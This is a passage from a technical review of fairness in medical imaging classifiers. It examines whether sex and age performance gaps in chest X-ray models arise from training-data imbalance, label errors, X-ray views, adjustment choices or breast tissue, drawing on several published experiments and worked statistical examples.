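*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) tests the objection about prevalence. The researchers trained one DenseNet-121 on CheXpert and another on MIMIC-CXR, then resampled the test sets so that White, Asian and Black patients were equal in number and similar in age and disease prevalence. They used a threshold that gave a false positive rate of 20% over all patients.

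Most of the race differences in error rates for "No Finding" went away. Black patients' false positive rate fell from 23% to 20% in CheXpert and from 25% to 21% in MIMIC-CXR. Part of the difference remained for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs).

They did not balance women against men, so the resampling doesn't show whether age or prevalence explains a sex gap. Their results do include AUROC by sex, before and after:

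| Test set and label | Women, original | Men, original | Women, resampled | Men, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, No Finding | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| CheXpert, pleural effusion | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| MIMIC-CXR, No Finding | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| MIMIC-CXR, pleural effusion | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

Before resampling, performance was as good for women as for men, or slightly better. The new gap of 0.02 in the first row is hard to interpret because the confidence intervals for the resampled sets were calculated as if repeated images were new ones. For example, the interval for Black patients' sensitivity on that label shrank from 0.80–0.88 to 0.80–0.82, although resampling added no patients.

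Glocker and colleagues also tested each network on the other dataset. On MIMIC-CXR, women had the higher AUROC for "No Finding" whether the network was trained on MIMIC-CXR (0.86 against 0.84) or on CheXpert (0.84 against 0.81). On CheXpert, the sexes were within 0.01 of each other with either network. The gap depended on which dataset the test patients came from, which suggests that something about those patients or their labels causes it. Women had the higher AUROC on MIMIC-CXR even though they were a minority in both training sets.

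The study also bears on whether networks use a patient's sex to detect disease. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) found that disease classifiers encode age and sex in their internal features, and linked this to gaps between groups. But Glocker and colleagues could predict sex with an AUROC above 0.90 from the features of a network trained only on everyday photographs. Finding this information in a classifier's features is therefore poor evidence that the classifier uses it. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023) introduced a more direct test, which is to vary how strongly a network encodes the attribute and check whether the gaps change too.

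### Sex gaps within single hospitals

Lotfinia and colleagues carried out the most extensive comparison within hospitals. They took nine public encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, and left them unchanged. For each encoder, they trained a simple classifier on those numbers for each of 13 findings, making 117 models in total. They pooled the training images from all the hospitals and gave each model one threshold, set to catch 80% of the images with the finding in a validation set.

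They evaluated the models on the four large collections and on VinDr-CXR, a smaller Vietnamese one, using a statistical test that resamples patients and corrects for the number of models. The number of models varies by collection because not every collection has labels for every finding.

| Test patients | Models | Significant sex gap in AUROC | Significant sex gap in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
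| All hospitals pooled | 117 | 28 | 106 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 117 | 0 | 93 |
| CheXpert | 117 | 0 | 55 |
| NIH | 54 | 0 | 0 |
| PadChest | 54 | 8 | 46 |
| VinDr-CXR | 90 | 0 | 36 |

The 28 gaps in the pooled data may have two explanations. Hospitals differ in their patients, labels and share of women, so a difference between hospitals can look like a difference between the sexes. The pooled test set also has about three times as many patients as the largest single hospital, so smaller gaps can be detected. The table alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

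Lotfinia and colleagues also averaged each model's sex gap over the hospitals, then over combinations of hospital, X-ray view and age band. None of the 117 models had a significant average gap in AUROC in any of these comparisons, but between 101 and 107, depending on the comparison, had a significant average gap in false positive rate. This gap arises mostly because the models give one sex higher scores. In MIMIC-CXR, the sex with the lower false positive rate also had the lower sensitivity in 102 of the 117 models, compared with about 59 expected by chance.

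For the sex gap averaged over hospitals, the median critical value was 0.035, so in a typical model a smaller gap could not be statistically significant. A gap of that size is large enough to matter. If one sex had an AUROC of 0.85 and the other 0.815, with normally distributed scores and a false positive rate of 20% for both, the model would find 73% of cases in the first group and 67% in the second. Lotfinia and colleagues give no critical value for sex once view and age are also fixed. For race, the critical value rose from 0.066 with only hospital fixed to 0.143 with all three fixed, so the sex comparisons that fix all three could probably miss gaps larger than 0.035 too.

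The method averages the sizes of the gaps and ignores their direction, which makes small gaps harder to detect when they all run the same way, such as when AUROC is slightly lower for women in every hospital. Suppose the true gap is 0.02 in each of five hospitals, with a standard error of 0.02 in each. An average that kept the sign would be significant about 60% of the time, and the unsigned average about 40%.

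The other feature is the correction for multiple tests. With 1,000 resamples, no p value can be below about 0.001. Lotfinia and colleagues corrected across 416 models in MIMIC-CXR, including 299 built as a further check. Under the Benjamini-Hochberg rule, at least nine of the 416 would have to reach the lowest possible p value before any could count as significant. A gap in only a few models therefore could not count as significant, however large it was, though a gap shared by most encoders for one finding could.

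Seven of the eight significant gaps in PadChest were for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), and the eighth was for consolidation. For cardiomegaly, AUROC was 0.023 to 0.036 higher for women than for men. The seven models use different encoders but were tested on the same patients, so their results provide little more evidence than one result would.

The cause is unknown. It could be a different mix of views, because the heart looks larger on a bedside (AP) image, but Lotfinia and colleagues tested views only in averages over several hospitals. The X-ray machine could also be responsible. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) tested a vision-language model on PadChest, whose images were all read at one hospital, and found an AUROC for cardiomegaly of 0.917 on images marked IDC and 0.893 on images marked PMS, apparently two makers of X-ray machine.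 That difference is about as large as the smaller sex gaps.

### Why other studies found sex gaps

Rafferty and Rajan had found that AUROC was 0.032 to 0.055 higher for men in three of the same collections. Newer results on the NIH images are closer to those of Lotfinia and colleagues. *CLARiTy* (2025), which describes a chest X-ray classifier, reports a sex gap of 0.001 to 0.003 on 25,595 NIH test images. The MedCLIP study found no notable sex difference for pneumothorax on the NIH images.

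Rafferty and Rajan's NIH test set was much smaller, so chance could account for much of the difference there. Chance is less likely to explain the difference on CheXpert. For that dataset, they trained a whole network on standard images from a single hospital, and only 34% of the images were of women. Lotfinia and colleagues fitted their classifiers to images from several hospitals without changing the encoders. If a shortage of women in the training data causes a gap, Rafferty and Rajan's design is more likely to reveal it.

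Some earlier gaps are for "No Finding", which is not among the 13 findings that Lotfinia and colleagues tested. *MEDFAIR* reported a significant sex gap of 0.014 for that label in MIMIC-CXR.

The two studies' different results for pleural effusion are harder to explain. Glocker and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.91 for women and 0.89 for men in MIMIC-CXR, whereas none of Lotfinia and colleagues' models had a significant sex gap at that hospital. Glocker and colleagues did not adjust for repeated images of the same patient, but a rough calculation suggests that a gap of 0.02 in a test set of 55,262 images would still be significant if they had. The results more likely differ because of the models or the choice of images. Glocker and colleagues trained the whole network, and Lotfinia and colleagues left out images with uncertain labels. Neither study tested whether these choices affect the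 gap.

A third report, *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2023), also by Glocker's group, used a different measure to compare a chest X-ray foundation model with a network trained on CheXpert. It found clear differences between women and men in the foundation model's internal features, and no obvious ones in the other network's. According to a Radiological Society of North America press release, *AI Chest X-ray Model Analysis Reveals Race and Sex Bias* (2023), the foundation model's performance for women on "No Finding" was 6.8% to 7.8% below its average over all groups.

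Those percentages refer to Youden's J, the sensitivity minus the false positive rate, at one threshold. If the false positive rate is 20% and scores are normally distributed, a fall in J from 0.55 to 0.51 corresponds to a fall in AUROC of only about 0.02. A gap that looks large as a percentage of J can therefore be an AUROC gap too small for Lotfinia and colleagues to usually detect.

### Age gaps within single hospitals

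The results for age were different. With the hospitals pooled, 101 of the 117 models had a significant age gap in AUROC, and all 117 had one in the false positive rate. When Lotfinia and colleagues averaged the gaps within hospitals, 64 models still had a significant gap in AUROC and 116 in the false positive rate. Neither differences between hospitals nor a shift in scores can explain all of these gaps.

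The paper compares four age bands, from under 40 to 80 and over, but gives no critical value for age. Without one, we can't tell how large a gap could have gone undetected in the 53 models without a significant gap. The critical value is probably higher for age than for sex, because chance gaps are larger among four bands than between two groups, and some of the bands are very small.

Age also explains some of the AUROC gaps between patients with different kinds of US health insurance. Within hospitals, 59 of the 117 models had a significant gap between insurance groups. Patients aged 60 or over had 81% of the X-rays under Medicare, compared with 28% under Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared insurance groups within age bands, no AUROC gap was significant. However, the critical value was then 0.107, so part of the change may be due to a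 loss of statistical power.

In skin and retinal images, none of the age gaps in AUROC was significant, but all the age gaps in the false positive rate were, with medians of 0.32 and 0.42 respectively. These test sets were much smaller than the chest X-ray ones, so real AUROC gaps could have gone unnoticed.

The direction of the age gap varies between studies. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* found much lower AUROCs in older patients for "No Finding" in MIMIC-CXR. *CLARiTy* had its lowest AUROC in patients under 40 in the NIH collection. The table gives results for the higher-resolution version of *CLARiTy*, averaged over the disease labels.

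| NIH test images | Number | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All | 25,595 | 0.825 |
| Under 40 | 8,411 | 0.770 |
| 40 to 59 | 11,222 | 0.821 |
| 60 to 74 | 5,412 | 0.812 |
| 75 and over | 550 | 0.814 |
| Standard view (PA) | 11,096 | 0.822 |
| Bedside view (AP) | 14,499 | 0.803 |

The overall AUROC is higher than that of any age band and of either view, probably because it also counts pairs that cross groups.

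### Explanations of the age gap

One explanation is that older patients have more illnesses, which makes each one harder to detect. *CheXbreak* (2021) found that, for many diseases, age helped predict which CheXpert images ten models would get wrong. It noted that older people tend to have more illnesses but did not test whether those illnesses caused the errors.

A related explanation is that older patients' disease-free images more often show some other illness. There is indirect evidence for this. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) sorted patients by how likely they were to have a finding, judged from information other than the X-ray. The AUROC was lower where the finding was more likely:

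| Finding | Least likely quarter | Most likely quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) | 0.831 | 0.738 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.809 | 0.728 |
| Consolidation | 0.854 | 0.778 |
| Oedema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.900 | 0.812 |

All four differences are significant. When doctors have good reason to suspect oedema in a patient who doesn't have it, the patient probably has something that resembles it. If older patients are more often in the top quarter, that will lower their AUROC. But the comparison is not by age, so it shows only that case mix can produce a gap of this size. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would compare diseased images in each age band only with images that show no finding at all.

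Bedside images are a better-tested explanation. In the NIH results, their AUROC is about 0.02 lower, which seems too little to explain the age gap there. If one age band had 50 percentage points more bedside images than another, that difference would produce a gap of roughly 0.01, but the gap between the highest and lowest bands is 0.05. Rafferty and Rajan found a large age gap in CheXpert using only standard images, so view may contribute but can't be the whole cause. Lotfinia and colleagues compared the sexes within each view, but not age groups.

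Label errors could also lower the measured AUROC for older patients, even if their images are no harder to read. Suppose the true AUROC is 0.90 in every age band, but 10% of the older patients recorded as disease-free actually have the disease. A diseased image outranks one of those mislabelled images only half the time, so the measured AUROC for older patients is 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86. These studies don't show whether label errors differ this much by age.

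A shortage of training images for some age bands seems a weaker explanation for the NIH results. Patients aged 75 or over make up only 2% of the test images, and presumably a similar share of the training images, but their AUROC is close to that of the largest band. Under-40s make up a third of the images and have the lowest AUROC. *CLARiTy* notes that several of the diseases are less common in under-40s, which makes their average AUROC less certain.

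### What adjustment can hide

Adjusting for the X-ray view can make an age gap disappear even though the classifier still misses more cases in one age group. Suppose a classifier finds 80% of cases on standard images and 60% on bedside images, whatever the patient's age, and has the same false positive rate on both. Within each view there is no age gap. But if 70% of older patients with the disease have bedside images, compared with 20% of younger ones, the classifier finds 66% of cases in older patients and 76% in younger ones. A hospital that saw only the adjusted result would not know that the classifier misses ten more cases per hundred older patients with the disease than per hundred younger ones.

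The adjusted figure is still useful because it points to a remedy. Here, the developer should improve the classifier on bedside images for patients of all ages. The unadjusted figure shows who would gain most. The same applies to differences between hospitals. If women more often go to the hospital where a classifier works badly, they are worse off even though it works equally well for women and men within each hospital.

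Differences in severity may also result from unequal care. If doctors send women for an X-ray later than men, the women's disease will be more advanced and easier to see, so their AUROC may be higher even though the delay has harmed them. Adjusting for severity would remove this misleading advantage, but no AUROC, adjusted or not, would reveal the delay.

Adjustment can even create a gap. Suppose half the diseased patients of each sex have mild disease, and a classifier has an AUROC of 0.76 on mild cases and 0.98 on severe ones, so both sexes have an overall AUROC of 0.87. Half the diseased patients of each sex get bedside images, but doctors choose them for different reasons, so 70% of the diseased women with bedside images have mild disease, compared with 30% of the men. The AUROC on bedside images is then 0.83 for women and 0.91 for men, and the values are reversed on standard images.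 Someone who looked only at bedside images would conclude that the classifier was worse for women.

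## Experiments that change who is in the training data

Researchers test whether a shortage of one group in the training data lowers that group's AUROC. They train the same network several times with different shares of the group, such as women, and test every version on the same patients.

If imbalance causes the AUROC gap, each group should do best when it dominates the training data, and the gap should close and then reverse as the proportions change. If men's AUROC is higher by the same amount at every ratio, the cause must be something else. Both can also be at work. The invented figures below are the women's AUROC minus the men's:

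| Cause of the gap | 0% women in training | 50% women | 100% women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imbalance | −0.04 | 0.00 | +0.04 |
| Something else | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Both | −0.07 | −0.03 | +0.01 |

When both causes are present, balanced training data leave an AUROC gap of 0.03, and AUROC is equal for the two sexes only when about 88% of the training images are of women. Milder disease or worse labels among the women in the test set than among the men can produce the constant part of the gap, but they can't easily explain why the gap changes with the sex ratio of the training data, because the test patients stay the same.

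### Five ratios of women to men

Most later work on imbalance builds on an experiment by Larrazabal and colleagues. They trained DenseNet-121 on sets of NIH X-rays in which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the images were of women, then computed the AUROC for each of 14 diseases separately in women and men. They repeated this with 20 random splits of the images, and confirmed the pattern on CheXpert and with two other convolutional networks, ResNet and Inception-v3. The DenseNet was pretrained on everyday photographs, so the images in the experiment were the only X-rays it was trained on.

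The women's and men's images included the same number of cases of each disease. Without this control, a network could have learned to use sex as a shortcut for predicting disease. *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* (2025) shows this problem in photoacoustic scans (which use laser light and ultrasound) of patients with narrowed leg arteries. Models performed significantly worse when the disease was more common in one sex in the training data.

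For both women and men, networks trained only on the other sex had a lower AUROC than networks trained only on the same sex. Even when a sex made up 25% of the training images, its average AUROC over all the diseases was significantly lower than with balanced data. But the AUROC with balanced data did not differ significantly from the AUROC with training only on the sex being tested.

Replacing half of the training images of women with images of men lowered the network's performance for women little or not at all. Larrazabal and colleagues conclude that diverse data help a network to generalise. The result also fits a simpler explanation, that the benefit of extra images of women levels off and images of men provide much of the information the network needs to detect disease in women.

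The tests compare 20 results at one ratio with 20 at another, so even a small drop in AUROC can be statistically significant. If the AUROC varies between repeats with a standard deviation of 0.01, a drop of 0.01 is about three times its standard error.

The experiment is good evidence that a severe shortage of one sex in the training data lowers that sex's AUROC. It is weaker evidence about the gaps in published audits, because women account for 41% to 50% of the images in the four large public collections, and the nearest ratios tested were 25% and 50%. The main comparisons are also between networks tested on the same sex, not between women and men at a given ratio. The results therefore fit both the first and the last row of the invented table, and don't show whether a gap remains with balanced data.

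Larrazabal and colleagues fixed the total number of training images, so every added image of a woman replaced one of a man. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of having few women from the effect of women being a small share of the data. The researchers also matched the sexes on disease but not on age, X-ray view or severity, so adding women to the training data also adds whatever else is typical of women's X-rays at that hospital.

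Researchers have nevertheless come to expect models to do better on groups with more data. *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025) found a slightly higher AUROC for women in ultrasound images of the heart and calls this unintuitive for that reason, although the difference was not significant.

### Eleven ratios for COVID-19

Álvarez-Rodríguez, de Moura and colleagues (2022), in *Does imbalance in chest X-ray datasets produce biased deep learning approaches*, described the loss that Larrazabal and colleagues found as not large, and looked for a similar effect in COVID-19 detection. They trained DenseNet-161 to distinguish COVID-19 from normal X-rays, from other pneumonia, or from a mixture of the two. For each task they used 700 COVID-19 images and varied the share of women's images among them from 0 to 100% in 10-point steps, with five repeats at each ratio.

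The average accuracy was between 0.970 and 0.989 in every version, and they conclude that sex had no clear influence. This is weak evidence against the earlier result, for several reasons:

- They report accuracy for women and men together, not AUROC for each sex. The test images apparently came from the same 1,400 images as the training data. If so, the version with no men among its COVID-19 patients had none to test on either, and any loss for men would not show.
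- Only the COVID-19 images changed. The 700 comparison images were always half women and half men, so in the all-women version every man in the data was free of COVID-19. That mixes a shortage of men with a difference in prevalence.
- The COVID-19 images came from a Spanish hospital group and the others from the NIH collection. A network that recognises where an image was taken could reach a high accuracy at any sex ratio. The best detector that Harkness and colleagues tested on new patients in Leeds had an AUROC of only 0.78.

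Age had a clearer effect. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues trained networks on one age band at a time, from under 40 to 80 and over, and tested them on the others. As the imbalance explanation predicts, accuracy in all three tasks was highest for patients close in age to those in the training data and fell slightly as the age gap grew.

The age bands differed in size, with 1,496 COVID-19 images for ages 60 to 70 and 105 for ages 80 and over in the comparison with normal X-rays. This makes it hard to compare one network with another, but it doesn't explain why a single network did worse the further patients were from its training age.

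### Detectors trained only on healthy X-rays

An anomaly detector learns only from images of healthy people and gives an image a higher score the less it resembles them. If the training data contain few women, the detector may give healthy women high scores, causing false alarms.

In *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection*, Meissen, Breuer and colleagues (2024) varied each patient group's share of the training images from 0 to 100%, using MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and the NIH collection. They kept the total number of images constant and trained a model ten times on each mix. Their test sets had equal numbers of women and men, and half of the images showed disease. In separate experiments, they compared patients aged 31 or under with those aged 61 or over.

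Their measure, sAUROC, has a confusing name. It stands for "subgroup-AUROC", but only the disease-free images come from the subgroup, while the diseased images come from everybody. For women, it is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased image of either sex scores above a randomly chosen disease-free image of a woman. When half of the diseased images are of women, this is:

women's sAUROC = ½ × women's AUROC + ½ × xAUC (diseased man above disease-free woman)

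A shift in scores therefore affects the sAUROC. In the earlier example, where women's scores were all 0.5 higher, the ordinary AUROC is 0.92 for both sexes, but the sAUROC is 0.89 for women and 0.94 for men.

Meissen and colleagues found that a group's sAUROC rose almost linearly with its share of the training data, and they call these relationships "fairness laws". They could predict a group's sAUROC at intermediate shares from the results at 0% and 100% alone, with an average error of about 0.006. Raising a group's share from 0% to 100% increased its sAUROC by 0.089 for women, 0.050 for men, 0.074 for younger patients and 0.040 for older patients.

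When the training data was balanced by sex, men still had a higher sAUROC than women in all three collections (0.71 against 0.60 in the NIH data). The gap was smallest when women made up 70% of the training data in CheXpert, 80% in MIMIC-CXR and 100% in the NIH collection. As in the last row of the invented table, the training ratio matters, but something else also lowers women's results. When the training data was balanced by age, older patients had the higher sAUROC in two collections and younger patients did in MIMIC-CXR.

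The ordinary AUROC showed none of this pattern on the NIH images. Adding training images of a group did not raise that group's AUROC, and adding men or older patients left every group's AUROC about the same or lower. The changes in sAUROC must therefore come mostly from shifts in scores between the groups.

Meissen and colleagues prefer sAUROC because separate thresholds are impossible when a patient's group is unknown, and impractical for many combinations of sex, age and race. That is a good reason to measure false alarms at a shared threshold. But because the "fairness laws" are based on sAUROC, they don't support the claim that having too few women in the training data makes a detector worse at ranking women's images.

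### When one group is harder to classify

If a disease is harder to detect in women, training on equal numbers of women and men may not be best. Claucich, Hooker and colleagues tested this first on simulated data in *Fairness of Deep Ensembles* (2025), which shares two authors with the 2020 experiment. They made the task harder for women by mislabeling some of their diagnoses in the training data. With no wrong labels, a 50/50 ratio gave the highest accuracy and the smallest gap between the sexes. As the share of wrong labels rose, the best ratio included more women.

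They then trained ResNet-50 networks to detect lung opacities in CheXpert images, using one image per patient and varying the sex ratio in steps of 10 percentage points. The best ratio was 60% women and 40% men. This supports the idea only slightly, because the difference in accuracy between the sexes was already small at 50/50, and one of several similar ratios may come out best by chance.

*Evaluating the impact of sex bias on AI models in musculoskeletal ultrasound* (2025) found that, on scans of swollen knee joints, networks trained only on men did worse than those trained only on women or on both. If imbalance were the only cause, each single-sex network should do best on its own sex, so the images of men may have been less useful for training. But the networks trained on women gave more false positives on men's images, which fits the imbalance explanation better.

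### Wrong labels in one group

A group that makes up half of the training data can still be at a disadvantage if its labels are less accurate. In *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) changed 25% of one group's positive training labels to negative to imitate missed diagnoses. The group was women in comparisons by sex and patients aged 60 or over in comparisons by age. They trained ten networks on the altered labels and ten on the originals, then tested all of them on unaltered labels.

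Their theory is that the harm depends on whether the network can tell the groups apart. Suppose an X-ray pattern appears in equal numbers of women and men, and 60% of the patients of each sex who have the pattern have the disease. After the change, 45% of the women with this pattern have a positive label, compared with 60% of the men. A network that can recognise sex learns to give these women a score of 0.45 and the men 0.60. At a threshold of 0.5, it calls all of these women negative, including the 60% who have the disease. A network that can't recognise sex gives everyone with the pattern the average score, 0.525, and calls them all positive.

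To measure how easily networks can tell groups apart, Jones and colleagues trained separate networks to predict sex or age group from the image. The table shows the AUROC of those predictions:

| Images | Sex | Age under 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR | 0.986 | 0.930 |
| Chest X-rays, CheXpert | 0.980 | 0.920 |
| Skin images, HAM10000 | 0.723 | 0.803 |
| Retinal images, PAPILA | 0.642 | 0.812 |

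The results supported the theory. Where the AUROC for telling groups apart was below 0.9, the wrong labels caused no significant loss of accuracy. Above 0.9, the mislabelled group generally lost more accuracy the easier it was to recognise, while the other group was mostly unharmed. Worse labels for women would therefore harm women most in chest X-rays.

The networks also seemed to use sex only when it helped predict the labels. Jones and colleagues froze the trained networks and retrained the last layer to predict the patient's group. After training on altered labels, the amount of information about the group in the networks rose with the amount in the images. After training on the original labels, the two were not significantly linked.

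The loss was in accuracy at a threshold, and it may not appear in the AUROC. If 25% of women's positive labels are randomly changed to negative, a network that learns the labels perfectly will multiply every woman's predicted probability of disease by 0.75. This doesn't change how the women are ranked, so the AUROC among them stays the same. In practice, noisy labels make learning harder, which can lower the AUROC. Errors concentrated in certain images, such as bedside ones, would also change the ranking.

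### Pretrained networks

Many developers now start from a network already trained on medical images and adapt it to a particular disease. For chest X-rays, the sex ratio of the images used to adapt the network seems to matter very little.

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025), Alloula, Jones and colleagues first trained a DenseNet-121 to detect pleural effusion on a random sample of 33,237 MIMIC-CXR images. They then trained it further on 22,353 images, varying each group's share from 0 to 100% in 10-point steps. They did the same with skin images from HAM10000, using a different type of network and far fewer images. The table shows how much a group's AUROC rose as its share went from 0 to 100%, averaged over the two groups. The figures come from straight lines fitted to the results of nine runs.

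| Images | Groups | Whole network trained further | Only the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | women, men | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| MIMIC-CXR | under 60, over 60 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| MIMIC-CXR | side view, frontal view | 0.012 | 0.000 |
| MIMIC-CXR | portable machine, fixed machine | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| HAM10000 | women, men | 0.032 | 0.005 |
| HAM10000 | under 50, over 50 | 0.044 | 0.004 |

For chest X-rays, changing the training data from all men to all women would change the AUROC gap between the sexes by only about 0.004. Rafferty and Rajan's gaps of 0.032 to 0.055 are roughly ten times as large. The type of X-ray machine had more effect than sex or age. Sex and age both had more effect in skin images than in chest X-rays.

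These results are compatible with those of Larrazabal and colleagues. About half of the images in the initial training were of women, so even the network trained on no women in the second step had already learned from some 16,000 X-rays of women. When Alloula and colleagues trained networks without the initial training, changing each group's share of the data had much larger effects, up to about ten times those seen when only the last layer was retrained. They also tested only one chest disease, fluid around the lungs, which may look more alike in women and men than other diseases do.

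They found no consistent sign that groups with few images in the initial training gained more from extra images later. Their own explanation is that a group's share matters when the network represents that group's images differently from other patients' images with the same diagnosis. They measure this by total variation distance, which is 0 if the two groups' features have identical distributions and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. For a network with fixed features and a retrained last layer, they prove that:

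change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2 × distance + change in overall accuracy

With a distance of 0.05 and a change of 0.002 in overall accuracy, changing the sex ratio could alter women's accuracy by at most 0.102. Most of the measured effects were far smaller than this limit, so the proof alone explains little. The better evidence is that groups further apart in the network's features were generally more sensitive to their share of the training data. When Alloula and colleagues forced the features of different groups closer together, this sensitivity disappeared. But overall accuracy fell from 0.794 to 0.737, so the network may have just learned less about the disease.

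Sex matters little here, even though networks can recognise it from a chest X-ray almost perfectly, because a disease can look the same in women and men even when the image clearly shows the patient's sex. Jones and colleagues corrupted the labels of one sex, so their networks could fit the training labels better by treating the sexes differently. Changing only the number of women creates no such advantage.

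Alloula and colleagues then tested two foundation models for chest X-rays, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, each trained on over a million images. They trained a classification layer on 16,000 MIMIC-CXR images, varying the share of images from each group. Balancing the sexes had little effect on accuracy, while balancing X-ray views or machines raised it by about 3 percentage points. Changing the sex ratio in the data used to train this layer is therefore unlikely to create or remove much of a gap between the sexes in these models.

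Other recent work gives mixed results. *The influence of sample size and covariate distributions on neuroanatomical normative modeling* (2026) varied the ratio of women to men from 1:10 to 10:1 in the training data for models of normal brain anatomy. Errors tended to be lower for the sex with more training data, and the difference grew with the imbalance. However, Alloula and colleagues cite evidence that results for women can stay level or fall as their share of the training data rises. That evidence comes from chest X-ray experiments by Weng and colleagues and from *Quantifying the Impact of Population Shift Across Age and Sex* (2024), which is about outlining abdominal organs in scans.

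The images a foundation model is first trained on may matter more, at least for age. In *Understanding pre-training data effects in retinal foundation models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one model on 904,170 retinal photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London and another on the same number from a diabetes programme in Shanghai, then adapted both to the same tasks.

| Pretraining images | London | Shanghai |
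|---|---|---|
| Women | 52.8% | 36.8% |
| Under 40 | 1.5% | 27.9% |
| 40 to 70 | 46.7% | 68.5% |
| Over 70 | 51.8% | 3.6% |

In one test on London patients, the Shanghai model's AUROC for diabetic eye disease was 0.073 higher than the London model's for patients under 40, and 0.047 lower for those over 70. The two models performed about equally well on patients in between. Each model outperformed the other on the age group more common in its own pretraining data, as the imbalance explanation predicts.

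The two sets of photographs also differ in ethnicity, cameras and disease prevalence, so this comparison doesn't isolate age. But when Zhou and colleagues added synthetic images to fill in the missing ages, the performance gaps between age groups shrank, which makes age a more likely cause.

They found no consistent difference by sex, but the test was weak because the shares of women differed by only 16 percentage points. Even if sex mattered as much as it did in the HAM10000 skin images, that difference would change women's AUROC by only about 0.005. Lotfinia and colleagues pretrained chest X-ray encoders on race-balanced data and still found no significant race gap in AUROC within a hospital, but they did not vary the share of women.

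## Chest X-ray experiments on breast tissue and chest drains

If women's AUROC is lower than men's whatever the sex ratio of the training data, something besides imbalance must contribute to the gap. One possible cause is the shadow of breast tissue over the lower lungs, which may hide disease in women. Experiments on pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) suggest that breast shadows are not the main cause of the gap for that disease. Later work suggests chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat pneumothorax, as a cause. There is strong evidence that networks rely on these drains, but the drains can probably produce only a small sex gap.

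### Breast shadows

Breast tissue absorbs some of the X-rays before they reach the detector, so the lung behind it looks whiter, as it also does in several lung diseases. Teaching material for doctors warns about this confusion: Radiology Masterclass' *Normal chest X-ray* advises readers not to mistake breast tissue for consolidation, and its *Thick soft tissue may obscure underlying structures* adds that large breasts can cover the outer corners at the bottom of the lungs and make it look as if there is fluid there. According to Loyola University Chicago's *Breast*, the lung base looks unusually clear when a patient has lost a breast.

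*Navigating the Spectrum*, which compares an AI program's findings with radiologists' readings, describes false pneumonia alarms by the program in younger patients with dense breast tissue, a mistake students can also make.

In *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023) used breast tissue to explain AUROC gaps. If breast tissue disturbs the image, the task is harder in women, and even the best possible model will do worse on them. They suggest this might be why, for pneumothorax and thickening of the lung's lining, some of the networks that Larrazabal and colleagues trained only on women still had a lower AUROC for women than for men. No disease in that experiment clearly showed the opposite pattern.

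The breast shadow can lower women's AUROC only if it disturbs the ranking among women, by hiding disease in some and imitating it in others. Raising every woman's score by the same amount would leave the AUROC unchanged. The effect should also be strongest for diseases at the bottom of the lungs, such as pleural effusion. Most of the experiments concentrate on pneumothorax, which is an odd choice because in a standing patient the air rises to the top of the chest, above the breasts.

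### One image per patient

Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, tested the breast hypothesis on frontal X-rays from the NIH collection and CheXpert. Some patients have so many images, up to 184 in one collection and 89 in the other, that they can dominate both training and testing. Weng and colleagues therefore kept one image per patient, choosing one that showed the disease if any did.

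They split the patients ten times into training, validation and test groups (60%, 10% and 30%). For each split and each disease, they trained three ResNet-50 networks on image sets in which 0%, 50% or 100% of the patients were women, keeping the number of training images fixed. They tested all three networks on the same patients, half of them women.

The ratio of men to women in the training data affected the results, strongly for some diseases. But for most combinations of disease and dataset, the gap did not reverse as the ratio changed, so imbalance was not the only cause. On the NIH images, men had the higher AUROC for pneumothorax at every ratio, even with networks trained only on women. On CheXpert, women had the higher AUROC.

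Weng and colleagues' rule for choosing images gave considerably higher AUROCs than picking each patient's image at random, especially on the NIH images. They take this as evidence that many images labelled "No Finding" do show disease. Another possible reason is that the rule makes the comparison easier, even if every label is right. It counts a patient as disease-free only if none of that patient's images carries the disease label. This excludes people whose pneumothorax has healed, who may still have a tube or scarring that resembles the diseased cases.

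### Cropping out the breasts

Weng and colleagues then cut off the lower two fifths of every image to leave only the part above the breasts. AUROC fell slightly for both women and men, and the gap between them remained.

Cropping also removes the lung bases and much of the heart. Pleural effusion usually shows at the lung bases, so a gap that remained after cropping would be weak evidence about the role of breast tissue. This is less of a problem for pneumothorax, where the air is usually higher up, so the gap that remained is reasonable evidence that breast shadows are not the main cause.

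Even there, the cropping experiment has limitations. When a patient is lying down, air from a pneumothorax can collect near the bottom of the lung, where cropping would remove it. A cut at a fixed height will also leave some breast tissue in some women's images. Chest drains for pneumothorax usually point towards the top of the chest, so much of the drain stays in the image.

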